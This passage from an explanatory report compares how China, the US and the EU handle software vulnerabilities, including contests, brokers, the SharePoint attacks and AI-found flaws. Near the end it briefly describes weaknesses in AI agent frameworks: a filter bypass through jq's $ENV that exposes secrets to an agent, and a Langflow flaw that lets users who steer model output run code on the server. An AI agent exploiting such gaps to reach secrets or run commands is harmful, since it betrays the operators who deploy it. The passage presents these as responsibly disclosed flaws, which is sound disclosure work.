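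| State hackers | The MSS or police would hand it over | Inference |

The response centre's partners are supposed to build the information into security services for their customers. They include the MSS office, a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches attack and defence, and Topsec, an army contractor that Cary and Del Rosso link to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. An intelligence service can therefore read reports that companies had to file with an industry ministry, though Cary and Del Rosso can't show that it has used any particular report in an attack.

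The MSS also has its own database, which doesn't depend on the 2021 rules. Security companies apply to become its "technical support units" and accept annual quotas. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 people to look for flaws and must submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. It must also warn the MSS of at least ten critical flaws that it has seen attackers using. The number of support units grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. By adding up the minimums, Cary and Del Rosso estimate that the companies employ at least 1,190 researchers, who supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical.

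Those totals are what companies are required to submit, since the MSS doesn't publish what each company sends. They amount to fewer than two flaws per researcher per year, which suggests that the quotas are easy to meet. The criteria that Cary and Del Rosso list don't stop a company from also telling the vendor. But these submissions reach the intelligence service more directly than reports to MIIT do, and the quotas cover many of the people most likely to find a serious flaw. Of the 103 companies on the MIIT membership lists that Cary and Del Rosso obtained, 48 also supply the MSS.

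Cary and Del Rosso judge that the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates these flaws for use in attacks. The strongest evidence is a 2017 statistical study by the security company Recorded Future, which found that the MSS database published severe flaws unusually late. Recorded Future inferred that the ministry had held them back for its hackers. After the study appeared, the MSS removed the database's historical data and started over, which makes an innocent explanation seem unlikely. However, the evidence is nine years old and predates the 2021 rules. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says that the Chinese system "likely" sustains one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws, but this is an estimate, and no outsider has counted them.

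It is also unclear whether MIIT tells vendors about flaws that others report. The response centre's public database listed a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that MIIT isn't passing reports on, because vendors would otherwise have released patches and the flaws would then have been listed. This fits the experience of at least one foreign firm, which told them that it submitted its own flaws to MIIT but received no reports about its products in return, while reports from Chinese researchers had fallen sharply. But the listings might also have dropped because vendors were slow to patch, or because researchers stopped reporting to a database that could no longer publish promptly.

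The system may also help Chinese defenders. If security companies can read the reports on the MIIT platform, they can write rules that detect attacks before a patch exists, as Trend Micro does for its customers. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access. They also doubt that early collection helps defence much, citing the security company Mandiant's figure of nine days between the report of a flaw and its patch. TrendAI's average head start of 115 days suggests a much longer wait for at least some flaws, and a longer wait makes an early report more useful to both defenders and attackers.

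According to Benincasa, Mandiant attributed more zero-day attacks in 2022 to Chinese state hackers than to those of any other country. Microsoft reported an increase in such attacks that year and called the new rules a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Chinese hackers could also have bought more flaws or found more themselves.

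### The Tianfu Cup until 2023

The Tianfu Cup opened in November 2018, two months after the government published its notice on contests. The notice prohibits using "high-value prizes to attract participants", in CSET's translation, but the Cup offered more than a million dollars. Either officials exempted it or they weren't enforcing the clause.

The iPhone exploit from that first edition is the best-documented case of a contest flaw ending up with state hackers. Qixun Zhao of Qihoo 360, Zhou's company, won the top prize of $200,000 for a chain of flaws that took control of fully updated iPhones, according to Fudzilla's *Apple iPhone flaw allowed China to target Uighur Muslims* (2021). In 2019 Apple announced that it had patched a flaw after an attack "narrowly focused" on websites with content related to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The Conversation's *A Chinese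 hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy* identifies this as the contest flaw and relays the allegation that the Chinese government acquired it to spy on Uyghurs. The claim that the two are connected comes from US officials and outsiders cannot fully verify it, though the target fits the accusation. It is also unclear who gave the exploit to the hackers; it could have been Zhao, his employer, the organisers or the police. The 2021 rules did not exist yet, and the notice then in force called for telling Apple as well as the police.

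Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, counts only two known cases in which hackers used a flaw soon after its disclosure at a contest or conference. One targeted pro-democracy groups in Hong Kong. Two is few for a country with so many contests and conferences, but there may be more, because attacks on small groups of dissidents are easy to miss and investigators rarely learn where a hacker got a flaw.

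A 2024 leak from i-SOON, a company that hacks for Chinese government agencies, showed some of the demand for flaws from the Tianfu Cup. Benincasa reproduces a message exchange in which i-SOON's chief executive, Wu Haibo, discussed whether the company could get them. Wu evidently thought someone might be able to supply them, but the exchange also suggests that a government contractor had no automatic right to them.

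The Cup's biggest year was 2021, when contestants won $1.9 million, more than Pwn2Own paid at either of its 2026 contests. According to a SecurityWeek report excerpted in Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*, they broke into Windows, Apple's iOS, Microsoft Exchange, the browsers Chrome and Safari, Adobe Reader and Asus routers, nearly all of which come from foreign vendors.

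There was no contest in 2022, and the 2023 edition turned to Chinese products such as those of Huawei and Xiaomi. Lawfare links this to the government's campaign to replace foreign technology, informally called "Delete America". If Chinese offices are going to depend on domestic software, its flaws need to be found first. Lawfare adds that the same flaws would be useful to China's security services, which watch people who use these products. Cary and Del Rosso make a similar point about the police ministry, which hacks targets inside China. A domestic flaw can therefore be used for both defence and repression, and the choice of targets alone doesn't show which the organisers intended.

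### January 2026

After two years without a contest, the MPS announced the new edition on 16 January 2026, less than two weeks before it opened. The Tianfu Cup's X account soon deleted its post about the contest. The contest website blocked visitors outside China and went offline afterwards, but researchers had already copied the list of targets. Benincasa analysed the event for Natto Thoughts, a publication on Chinese cyber threats.

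| Edition | Prize money | Main targets | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than $1 million on offer | iPhone and other widely used products | Public |
| 2021 | $1.9 million won | Mostly foreign products, including Windows, iOS and Chrome | Public |
| 2023 | No public figure | Chinese products, including Huawei's and Xiaomi's | Little public information |
| January 2026 | 1 million yuan (about $140,000) on offer | Foreign and Chinese products, including AI software | None from the organiser |

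The turn to domestic products did not last. VPN Central lists the iPhone 17, the Galaxy S24, Windows 11, macOS, Chrome and firewalls from the American company Palo Alto Networks among the targets, along with a Xiaomi phone and the Chinese messaging app WeChat. They also included Ollama, which runs AI models on a user's own computer, and LangChain, a toolkit for building AI agents. As at Pwn2Own, contestants had to make these AI tools run their commands.

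In one of the contest's new tracks, AI agents searched for flaws, so the organisers could compare tools as well as people. In another, contestants used public information about known flaws, or n-days, to build exploits that work reliably. Defenders can use these exploits to test whether a machine is safe, but attackers can also use them against every machine that has missed the update. The ban on sending undisclosed flaws abroad doesn't cover n-days.

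The prize fund was less than a tenth of what contestants won in 2021. The ministry may have been following the notice it signed in 2018, which discourages large prizes and says that government departments should "in principle" not organise commercial contests. A small fund makes the event look less commercial. Contestants who work for security companies may have had other reasons to come, such as the ministry's goodwill or the prospect of government contracts, though nobody has published their terms.

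Because the police organise the contest, the government learns of a winning exploit while it is under way, even without the 2021 rules. The first half of DeSombre's description is therefore very likely correct for this edition. It is not known when, or whether, the vendors were told. VPN Central states that they were not and that the flaws probably went into a state stockpile, but it bases this only on the silence afterwards and a loose reading of the 2021 rules. The police ministry's own notice calls for telling the vendor.

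The ministry stayed silent, but SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that the winner, Qihoo 360, whose founder had wanted flaws found by Chinese researchers to stay in China, advertised its first place. The company said its AI system had contributed to about half of the flaws it found at the contest and had spotted a critical one in Microsoft Office within minutes.

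## Western findings that governments, customers or buyers see first

China's police ministry has published nothing about what it did with the flaws from its January contest. American agencies also withhold flaws from vendors, but they follow a written procedure and publish a few of its results. Western companies pass flaws to customers or governments before they become public, sometimes without ever telling the vendor.

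### How American agencies choose what to keep

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide what to do with a flaw. An "equity" is a stake that some part of the government has in the flaw. For example, the NSA may want to use it to read a foreign ministry's mail, while the Treasury worries about American banks that run the same program. The White House published the current charter on 15 November 2017. Under it, the government either notifies the company or holds the flaw back for "operational or intelligence gathering purposes" (White House fact sheet, quoted in MDL, 2017, *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter*).

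The charter came six months after WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that hit more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. WannaCry relied on Windows flaws that the NSA had hoarded and somebody had leaked online (The Washington Times, 2017). The NSA had warned Microsoft before the outbreak, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, 59 days before WannaCry struck on 12 May. The worm therefore exploited an n-day, a flaw that was already known and patched. An earlier warning would have given users far longer to update, though some probably still would not have.

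Officials from ten departments and agencies, but no vendors, sit on the Equities Review Board, which makes the decisions. They come from the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Justice Department's representation includes the FBI, and the Defense Department's includes the NSA, which also runs the board's secretariat.

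Suppose an NSA analyst had found Clipsoft's missing length check on 1 March, before the independent researcher did. The NSA would send it to the secretariat with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other members, who then have five to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree with the recommendation. If they disagree, their specialists have another seven business days to discuss it. The board then tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't, and a member that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the process moves quickly, Clipsoft could hear about its flaw in March. If the board decides to keep the flaw, Clipsoft hears nothing, and the board must review the decision a year later.

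The charter groups the criteria under four headings:

- Defence covers how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether a patch would reach users.
- Operations covers how much intelligence or police evidence the flaw would yield, and whether the agencies could get it another way.
- Commerce covers the damage to the government's relations with industry if people learned that it had kept the flaw.
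- Foreign relations covers the same risk with allies.

Clipsoft's ten million office computers would favour disclosure, while a foreign ministry among the customers would count against it. The charter doesn't weight the criteria, so two boards could reach different decisions on the same facts.

Some flaws never reach the board. The charter excludes incorrect settings and the misuse of ordinary features, which a vendor often can't patch. Under the charter, agreements with private companies or foreign governments, including non-disclosure agreements, may also limit what the government can reveal. An agency can therefore buy a flaw on terms that forbid it to tell the vendor.

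The U.S. government can also buy the use of a method without learning how it works. The FBI did this in 2016, when it paid a contractor to get into the iPhone of one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. It then announced that it couldn't submit the method for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* calls such exceptions loopholes.

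The VEP covers only flaws that the government finds or acquires, and it gives the agencies no right to see what contestants sell at Pwn2Own. The agencies can even lose a flaw because of a contest, since the vendor will patch it if a contestant demonstrates one that the NSA has been keeping.

### Thirty-nine flaws in a year

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, the US government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new and ten came from reviews in earlier years, so the government had held at least ten flaws for some time before it changed its mind. ODNI doesn't know how many of the 39 now have a patch. By comparison, ZDI sent vendors 47 flaws from three days of Pwn2Own in Berlin in 2026.

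Outsiders can't work out what share of flaws the government keeps. US law, as published by govinfo, requires the Director of National Intelligence to give the intelligence committees of Congress a classified report each year on how many flaws agencies submitted for review. The 39 could be out of 45 or out of 400. The only public percentage is from 2015, when the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. It didn't say when it had disclosed them, and a flaw that the agency used for three years and then reported would count as disclosed.

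The 2023 figures seem to be the latest available to the public, although the law calls for a report every year. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, published them as the Biden administration was ending.

No new charter seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026 either. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process from the White House under President Obama, argue that the coming mass of AI-found flaws requires changes to it. The government has promoted Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for coordinating work on flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. If finders and vendors send their reports there, American officials will get an early look at many flaws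 that no agency found.

### What brokers pay

Many of the exploits that Western governments use come from contractors and brokers. Zerodium, a broker founded in 2015, described its customers as government institutions, mainly in Europe and North America. Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris, develops exploits for the US and its close allies. A broker typically tests an exploit, pays its finder, binds them to secrecy and sells it to one or more agencies. Other companies sell finished spyware, so the agency receives a suspect's messages and may never see the flaw. In either case, the maker of the flawed software usually learns of the flaw only when somebody detects an attack.

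Brokers have advertised far more for phone exploits than the $300,000 that Ikotas Labs won for its Pixel attack.

| Buyer | Target | Price | Who learns of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pwn2Own, October 2026 | Google Pixel 10 | $300,000, paid | Trend Micro, then Google |
| Apple's own reward programme, from November 2025 | iPhone, by an attack as advanced as commercial spyware | Up to $2 million, before bonuses | Apple |
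| Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, April 2024 | Android phone | Up to $5 million, offered | Its customers |
| Crowdfense, April 2024 | iPhone | $5 million to $7 million, offered | Its customers |
| Advanced Security Solutions, a start-up in the Emirates, August 2025 | Any smartphone, through a text message | Up to $20 million, offered | Its government customers |

The brokers' figures are advertised maximums, and nobody outside the trade knows how often they pay that much. The two firms in the Emirates don't publish customer lists, so some of what they buy may go to governments outside the West. Prices may also have changed since.

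Intelligence agencies also need more from an exploit than Pwn2Own does. A contest exploit has to work only once, on one phone, while an agency wants code that works nearly every time on several models, needs no tap from the victim and leaves few traces. Part of the price difference pays for the months of extra work this takes.

Brokers commonly pay in instalments that stop if the vendor fixes the flaw. Suppose a broker offers $1.5 million in four equal payments, the first on delivery and the rest at three-month intervals, and the vendor has a 15% chance of fixing the flaw in each interval. The deal is then worth about $1.19 million on average. The first payment, $375,000, is more than Pwn2Own paid for the Pixel.

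A researcher who can meet a broker's standard therefore gives up a lot of money by going to Pwn2Own. Some do so because they don't want to find out later that a government used their work against a journalist. Selling to a broker also requires trust, because the seller has to show enough to prove that the exploit works, and the broker could then take the idea without paying. At Pwn2Own, the price is public and judges watch the test. Winners can also talk about having won, while a broker's suppliers have to stay anonymous.

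Winning a contest can also help contestants enter the private market, as Ikotas Labs' pitch to criminal investigators suggests. A researcher with two methods of breaking into the same phone could also sell one to ZDI and the other to a broker.

Secret stocks of exploits can also end up with the wrong government. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager of Trenchant, pleaded guilty to stealing eight exploit components meant for the US government and its allies and selling them to a Russian broker. The sale meant Russia could use flaws that Trenchant's customers had not reported to the vendors.

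### SharePoint, May to August 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's document-sharing software, which many organisations run on their own servers. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa of the Vietnamese company Viettel took over a SharePoint server and won $100,000, according to InnovationAus' *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*. One flaw let him bypass the login and another let him run his own code on the server. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770* identifies the flaws as CVE-2025-49706 and CVE-2025-49704, which makes this one of the few cases where outsiders can trace a flaw from a contest to an attack.

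Like Trend Micro, Microsoft shares information about flaws early. Through its Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it tells security companies about flaws before it releases the patches, so that the companies can prepare defences for their customers. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) put the membership at around 100 companies, at least 19 of them Chinese.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
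|---|---|
| 16 May | Khoa demonstrates the attack in Berlin |
| 24 June | MAPP members receive a first notice about the flaws |
| 3 July | They receive a second notice |
| 7 July | They receive a third notice; Microsoft's later analysis dates the first attack attempts to this day |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch |
| 10 July | Khoa urges users to install it and writes that the exploit needs only one request |
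| 18 July | One group of attackers starts to install ransomware |
| 19 July | Microsoft confirms attacks that get round the patch |
| 22 July | Microsoft names three groups of attackers and has new patches out |
| 20 August | Microsoft confirms that it has limited what Chinese MAPP members receive |

The attackers used a crafted request to plant a small script on the server, and the script read out the server's cryptographic keys. An intruder with those keys could return even after the owner installed the patch, so Microsoft (2025) told customers to replace the keys as well. Dozens of government agencies and companies fell victim, according to *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. One was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons.

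Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups. It described two, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, as Chinese state actors that mostly steal secrets. The third, Storm-2603, was installing ransomware. Microsoft had only "moderate confidence" that this group was based in China, and it found no links between it and the other two. Microsoft did not claim that Beijing ran the whole campaign.

The leak is only suspected. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) cited unnamed people when it reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quoted Dustin Childs of ZDI, who supplied the dates of the three notices, as saying the most likely explanation was that "someone in the MAPP program used that information to create the exploits".

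The timing supports Childs. The first attempts came 13 days after the first notice and a day before anyone could have studied the patch. A precedent supports him too, as Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 after details of a Windows flaw leaked. But Microsoft's staff, ZDI's staff and Khoa's employer also knew about the flaws, and Childs works for ZDI, which an outsider would have to rule out. Somebody might also have found the flaws independently. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a conclusion.

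The larger wave of attacks in mid-July can be explained without a leak. From 8 July anyone could compare the old and new versions of SharePoint, and Khoa's post of 10 July mentioned that ZDI had already named the part of the program involved. The first patch was incomplete, and attackers worked out a variant. Help Net Security's *Microsoft SharePoint servers under attack via zero-day vulnerability (CVE-2025-53770)* reported that no fix for the variant was available on the weekend the attacks became public.

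In July Microsoft stopped sending Chinese members sample attack code. They now get "a more general written description" at the same time as the patch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Microsoft spokesman David Cuddy said the limit applied to members in countries "where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported.

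That reason is stronger in practice than in law. China's two-day reporting duty applies to the company that supplies the product, and a Beijing security firm doesn't supply SharePoint. But some Chinese security firms have quotas of flaws to submit to the Ministry of State Security, and a detailed notice from Microsoft would be an easy way to fill one. The limit also delays protection for Chinese organisations that rely on those firms.

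Microsoft learned of the flaws in May, as the Western model promises, and patched them in 53 days, well inside ZDI's deadline, but attackers were exploiting them a day before the patch. If the leak did happen, it came from Microsoft's practice of sharing details early with other companies so that they can protect customers sooner. A hundred companies can protect far more customers than Trend Micro can alone, but any one of them could leak the details. Trend Micro's encrypted filters protect fewer people but reveal much less about the flaws.

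### Europe's 24-hour duty

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Most of the law's other requirements start in December 2027. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from the Irish government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC Ireland), confirms that the reporting duty has begun. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported three days after the duty began that the website for filing reports was working.

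The manufacturer files one report, which goes to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country of its main establishment and, except in rare cases, to the EU agency ENISA at the same time. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, that CSIRT must pass the report on without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is sold.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 vulnerability rules |
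|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2026 | September 2021 |
| Who must report | Manufacturers, and organisations that support open-source projects if they take part in development | Companies that supply the product |
| Which flaws | Those that a malicious actor is exploiting | Any flaw in the company's product |
| Deadline | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 | Two days |
| Content | General information and a first assessment, then a final report within 14 days of a fix | Product, version, technical features, possible harm and number of users |
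| First recipient | A national response team and ENISA | The industry ministry, MIIT |
| Later recipients | Response teams in other EU countries where the product is sold | The police ministry's information centre and the national response centre, whose partners include an intelligence office |
| Exceptions | The first team may delay sharing on security grounds | None published |

Suppose Clipsoft sells its program in both China and the EU, and a researcher reports a flaw to it on 1 April. Clipsoft must notify MIIT by 3 April, but it doesn't have to tell the European authorities unless criminals use the flaw. At nine in the morning on 20 April, a customer sends Clipsoft proof that they are doing so. Clipsoft must then send the European authorities an early warning by nine the next morning and a fuller notification by nine on 23 April. If it releases a patch on 10 June, its final report is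 due on 24 June.

ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) limits the reporting duty to flaws that a "malicious actor" is currently exploiting. Demonstrating a flaw at Pwn2Own doesn't trigger it, because contestants aren't malicious actors. Had the duty existed in July 2025, Microsoft would have had to send a warning within a day of learning about the attacks on SharePoint. The Chinese groups already had the exploit by then, so a European intelligence service reading the warning would have learned of the flaw after they did. MIIT, by contrast, receives reports of flaws that nobody has exploited, which are much more valuable to an attacker.

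The European system still worries vulnerability specialists. In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating the law, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that it would give many government agencies a running list of unfixed flaws, which could leak or reach spies. Attackers may be using a flaw against only a few targets, and a leak would make it available to everyone. Some response teams are also close to intelligence services, and Spain's CCN-CERT is part of one. The option to delay sharing addresses some of these concerns, and the reports require less technical detail than China's. No misuse has come to light, but the system is less than three months old.

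Taken literally, Cuddy's phrase about countries that require reports to their governments now fits the EU too. A European MAPP member has to report exploited flaws in its own products, but not in Microsoft's.

### Cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government" and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to a joint statement that both published (Anthropic, 2026).

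They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. The public knows only that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and that the companies see no immediate threat.

Three American government agencies made the first disclosure on 2 December, saying that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to the newer standards. Eight technology companies backed the call, but the messages seemed to conflict, and cryptocurrency prices fell. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the joint statement as an attempt to calm things down.

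This is the clearest Western case of a government learning of a weakness long before the people who depend on the affected product. No single vendor can fix a mathematical weakness the way it could fix a flaw in Edge or SharePoint. Thousands of software makers have to switch to other algorithms, and many of them follow standards published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Someone who finds such a weakness and wants them to switch therefore has good reason to tell the US government first.

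The NSA, part of the US government, breaks codes as well as protecting them. A method for breaking widely used cryptography would be worth more to it than almost any software flaw, and outsiders can't check how it uses one. Its public behaviour looks defensive so far, because every organisation that switches to new cryptography early becomes harder to spy on. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA may have wanted to keep the methods from leaking, to be the only one who has them, or both. The companies seem to have carried on, and their statement argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

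Anthropic did not withhold every such finding. On 30 November it had announced a theoretical attack on cryptographic standards designed for the quantum era, also found by unreleased models, and published papers on it. Independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical, so publishing it endangered nobody, whereas the result Anthropic withheld might put people at risk.

No American law seems to have required either company to report. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked their cooperation to the commitments they made in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. A Chinese laboratory with the same finding would be banned from giving it to most foreigners and officially encouraged to report it to the state. The American companies voluntarily went to their government first, but they also announced publicly that the weaknesses exist. They set no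 date for publishing the methods, whereas ZDI publishes at least a limited advisory once its deadline passes.

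## Chinese findings that reach vendors and the public

Researchers in China have kept reporting flaws directly to American companies. By Benincasa's count, they supplied 27% of the flaws reported to Microsoft, Apple and Google's Android from 2017 to 2023. Researchers elsewhere supplied 59%, and the remaining reports were anonymous.

### Counting the credits

When a vendor publishes a notice about a flaw, it usually credits the finder and often names the finder's employer. These credits are the best public record of which countries' researchers still report to which vendors. Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022) gathered 24,100 entries from the notices of Microsoft, Apple, Red Hat, VMware and F5 for the Atlantic Council report *Dragon tails*. They matched the credited organisations to countries and looked for a drop in Chinese credits at three dates: July 2020, when a draft of China's reporting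 duty became public; July 2021, when the government published the vulnerability rules; and September 2021, when the rules took effect.

Chinese credits showed no significant change at Apple and VMware, and F5 had none to begin with. Red Hat's fell in April 2017, too early for the rules to be the cause. Microsoft's fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed low. Scott and colleagues would have expected about 27 a month, based on the earlier trend and credits to other countries.

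Nearly all of the fall in Chinese credits at Microsoft came from Qihoo 360, which had 691 of the 1,090 credits before July 2020 and only 11 of the 230 after it. Scott and colleagues therefore put most of the blame on the American government, because the Commerce Department had added Qihoo 360 to its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed companies, on 5 June 2020. They also considered whether Microsoft had made reporting less profitable. Microsoft did cut some rewards that July, but only after the drop, and other companies kept reporting the type of flaw that 360 had specialised in.

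Benincasa points to the 2020 resignation of Yuki Chen, who accounted for 68% of what 360's Vulcan team reported to Microsoft. Chen left with several colleagues to found a company called Cyber Kunlun. Going by Benincasa's percentages, Chen alone made about a quarter of all Chinese reports to Microsoft from 2021 to 2023. Benincasa allows that sanctions and job changes may both have played a part. The listing can't have ended all dealings, because he also records that Microsoft paid 360 researchers $200,000 in 2021 for a flaw in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines.

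His own count for Microsoft and Android runs to the end of 2023, later than the count by Scott and colleagues. For Apple, he used their data, which end in January 2022.

| Vendor | Chinese reports a month, 2017–2020 | Chinese reports a month, from 2021 | Chinese share, 2017–2020 | Chinese share, from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Android) | 19 | 19 | More than 50% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 18 | 22 | More than 25% | 18% |
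| Apple | 6 | 11 | About 15% | 28% |

The rules evidently didn't stop Chinese researchers from reporting to these three vendors. The table is weaker evidence that reporting grew, because the later period starts eight months before the rules took effect and the Apple figures cover only the first five months after. At Microsoft, anonymous reports fell from 23% of the total to 7%, so some of the apparent growth may come from people who would once have withheld their names. Other vendors may have fared worse, as the foreign firm that spoke to Cary and Del Rosso did.

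Counts of Chinese credits can also miss flaws that Chinese researchers reported. About a quarter of the entries from Apple, Microsoft and Red Hat name only individuals, whom Scott and colleagues did not assign to a country. And when 360's credits at Microsoft fell sharply, credits with no known country rose by a similar amount for about five months. Scott and colleagues suspect that Microsoft was still publishing flaws that 360 had reported earlier, without crediting it.

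Vendors did lose Chinese teams' participation in Pwn2Own. In 2021, contestants at the Tianfu Cup demonstrated 30 successful exploits against American products, 40% more than at Pwn2Own that year. In 2022 and 2023 nobody tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel at Pwn2Own, which Benincasa attributes to the absence of the Chinese teams that had specialised in them. Another reason could be that brokers pay far more than Pwn2Own for iPhone exploits. By October 2026 contestants were attacking the Pixel again.

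### 360 and its thousand flaws

Dustin Childs of ZDI said in a 2025 article carried by Insurance Journal that outsiders see the results of Chinese contests only when someone uses them against a victim. The winner of the January 2026 Tianfu Cup has since made claims that outsiders can partly check against Microsoft's credits for reported flaws.

360 Digital Security Group, the Qihoo 360 business that won, says the AI system it used there has found nearly 1,000 previously unknown flaws. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 are serious and that the affected products include Windows, Android and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. It gives CVE numbers for two of the flaws.

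One is CVE-2026-32190, the Office flaw that the system is supposed to have spotted within minutes. 360 says it had gone unnoticed for about eight years. Microsoft (2026) published a fix on 14 April and rated the flaw critical. Office could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, and an attacker could exploit this through the preview pane, much as in the Clipsoft example. Microsoft thanked an anonymous finder and "Li Shuang, willJ and Guang Gong with Vulnerability Research Institute".

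The name 360 is missing, but Guang Gong is a well-known 360 researcher. According to Benincasa, he found nearly all the flaws that the company's Alpha team reported to Android, and in 2018 he won $112,000, then Google's largest reward. So 360 probably found this flaw and probably told Microsoft about it. Either company might have preferred to leave out 360's name because 360 is under American trade restrictions. Microsoft didn't say in its notice how the flaw was found, so 360 is the only source for the eight years and the few minutes.

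Microsoft also doesn't publish the date it learned of the flaw. If 360 found the flaw for the contest and reported it when the event closed on 30 January, the fix took 74 days, which is within ZDI's limit. If 360 waited until March, Microsoft fixed the flaw very quickly, and the Chinese police may have had the details for weeks before Microsoft did. When it released the fix, Microsoft knew of no attacks using the flaw. The anonymous credit suggests that somebody else had also found it, in which case keeping it secret in Beijing would not have prevented others from knowing about it.

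The second flaw, CVE-2026-24293, is in a Windows networking driver. GCVE, a public database of flaws, lists it as a way for an attacker to gain higher privileges. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with the discovery, and sees this as a reason to doubt 360. 360 may have claimed somebody else's work, or it may have found the flaw independently and told only the Chinese authorities. Several people often find the same flaw, as at Pwn2Own, and a vendor can credit only those who report it.

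That leaves one flaw with a matching credit out of nearly 1,000. Many of the others may be waiting for patches, and the gap is not unique to Chinese companies. SecurityWeek noted in the same article that Anthropic had claimed to have found thousands of flaws, while only a few dozen public CVE numbers were credited to it.

360 has a commercial reason to exaggerate because it now offers its own flaw-finding platform, Tulongfeng. The company's founder called Anthropic's Mythos model a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that China could not leave such a capability in American hands alone, according to OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*. 360 did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about its claims for a story that Insurance Journal also carried. Benincasa, who compiled the claims, thinks the underlying ability is maturing even if 360 has overstated some of the results.

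### Tencent's 33 flaws and GEEKCON

Tencent, whose researchers used to compete with 360's at Pwn2Own, made a smaller claim that is easier to check. In April 2026 its Zhuque Lab announced that AI agents had found 33 zero-days, 17 of them critical or high-risk, and that it had reported them all to the affected open-source projects. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* gives identifiers for several, so readers can look up the projects' own notices.

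Eighteen of the flaws were in OpenClaw, and its developers have fixed them all. One involved jq, a tool for reading data files, which OpenClaw lets an AI agent run because it seems harmless. To stop the agent from reading the passwords and keys stored in the server's settings, OpenClaw's developers blocked the word "env", but they overlooked jq's built-in variable $ENV, which holds the same information. Another flaw was in Langflow, a program for building AI agents. To check code written by a language model, Langflow's assistant ran it on the server, so a logged-in user who could influence the model's output could run any code there.

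Tencent says that the projects have acknowledged all 33 flaws, and elsewhere that all 33 are being disclosed or repaired, so some may not have had a patch in April. The account is still good evidence that a large Chinese company tells foreign developers about the flaws it finds.

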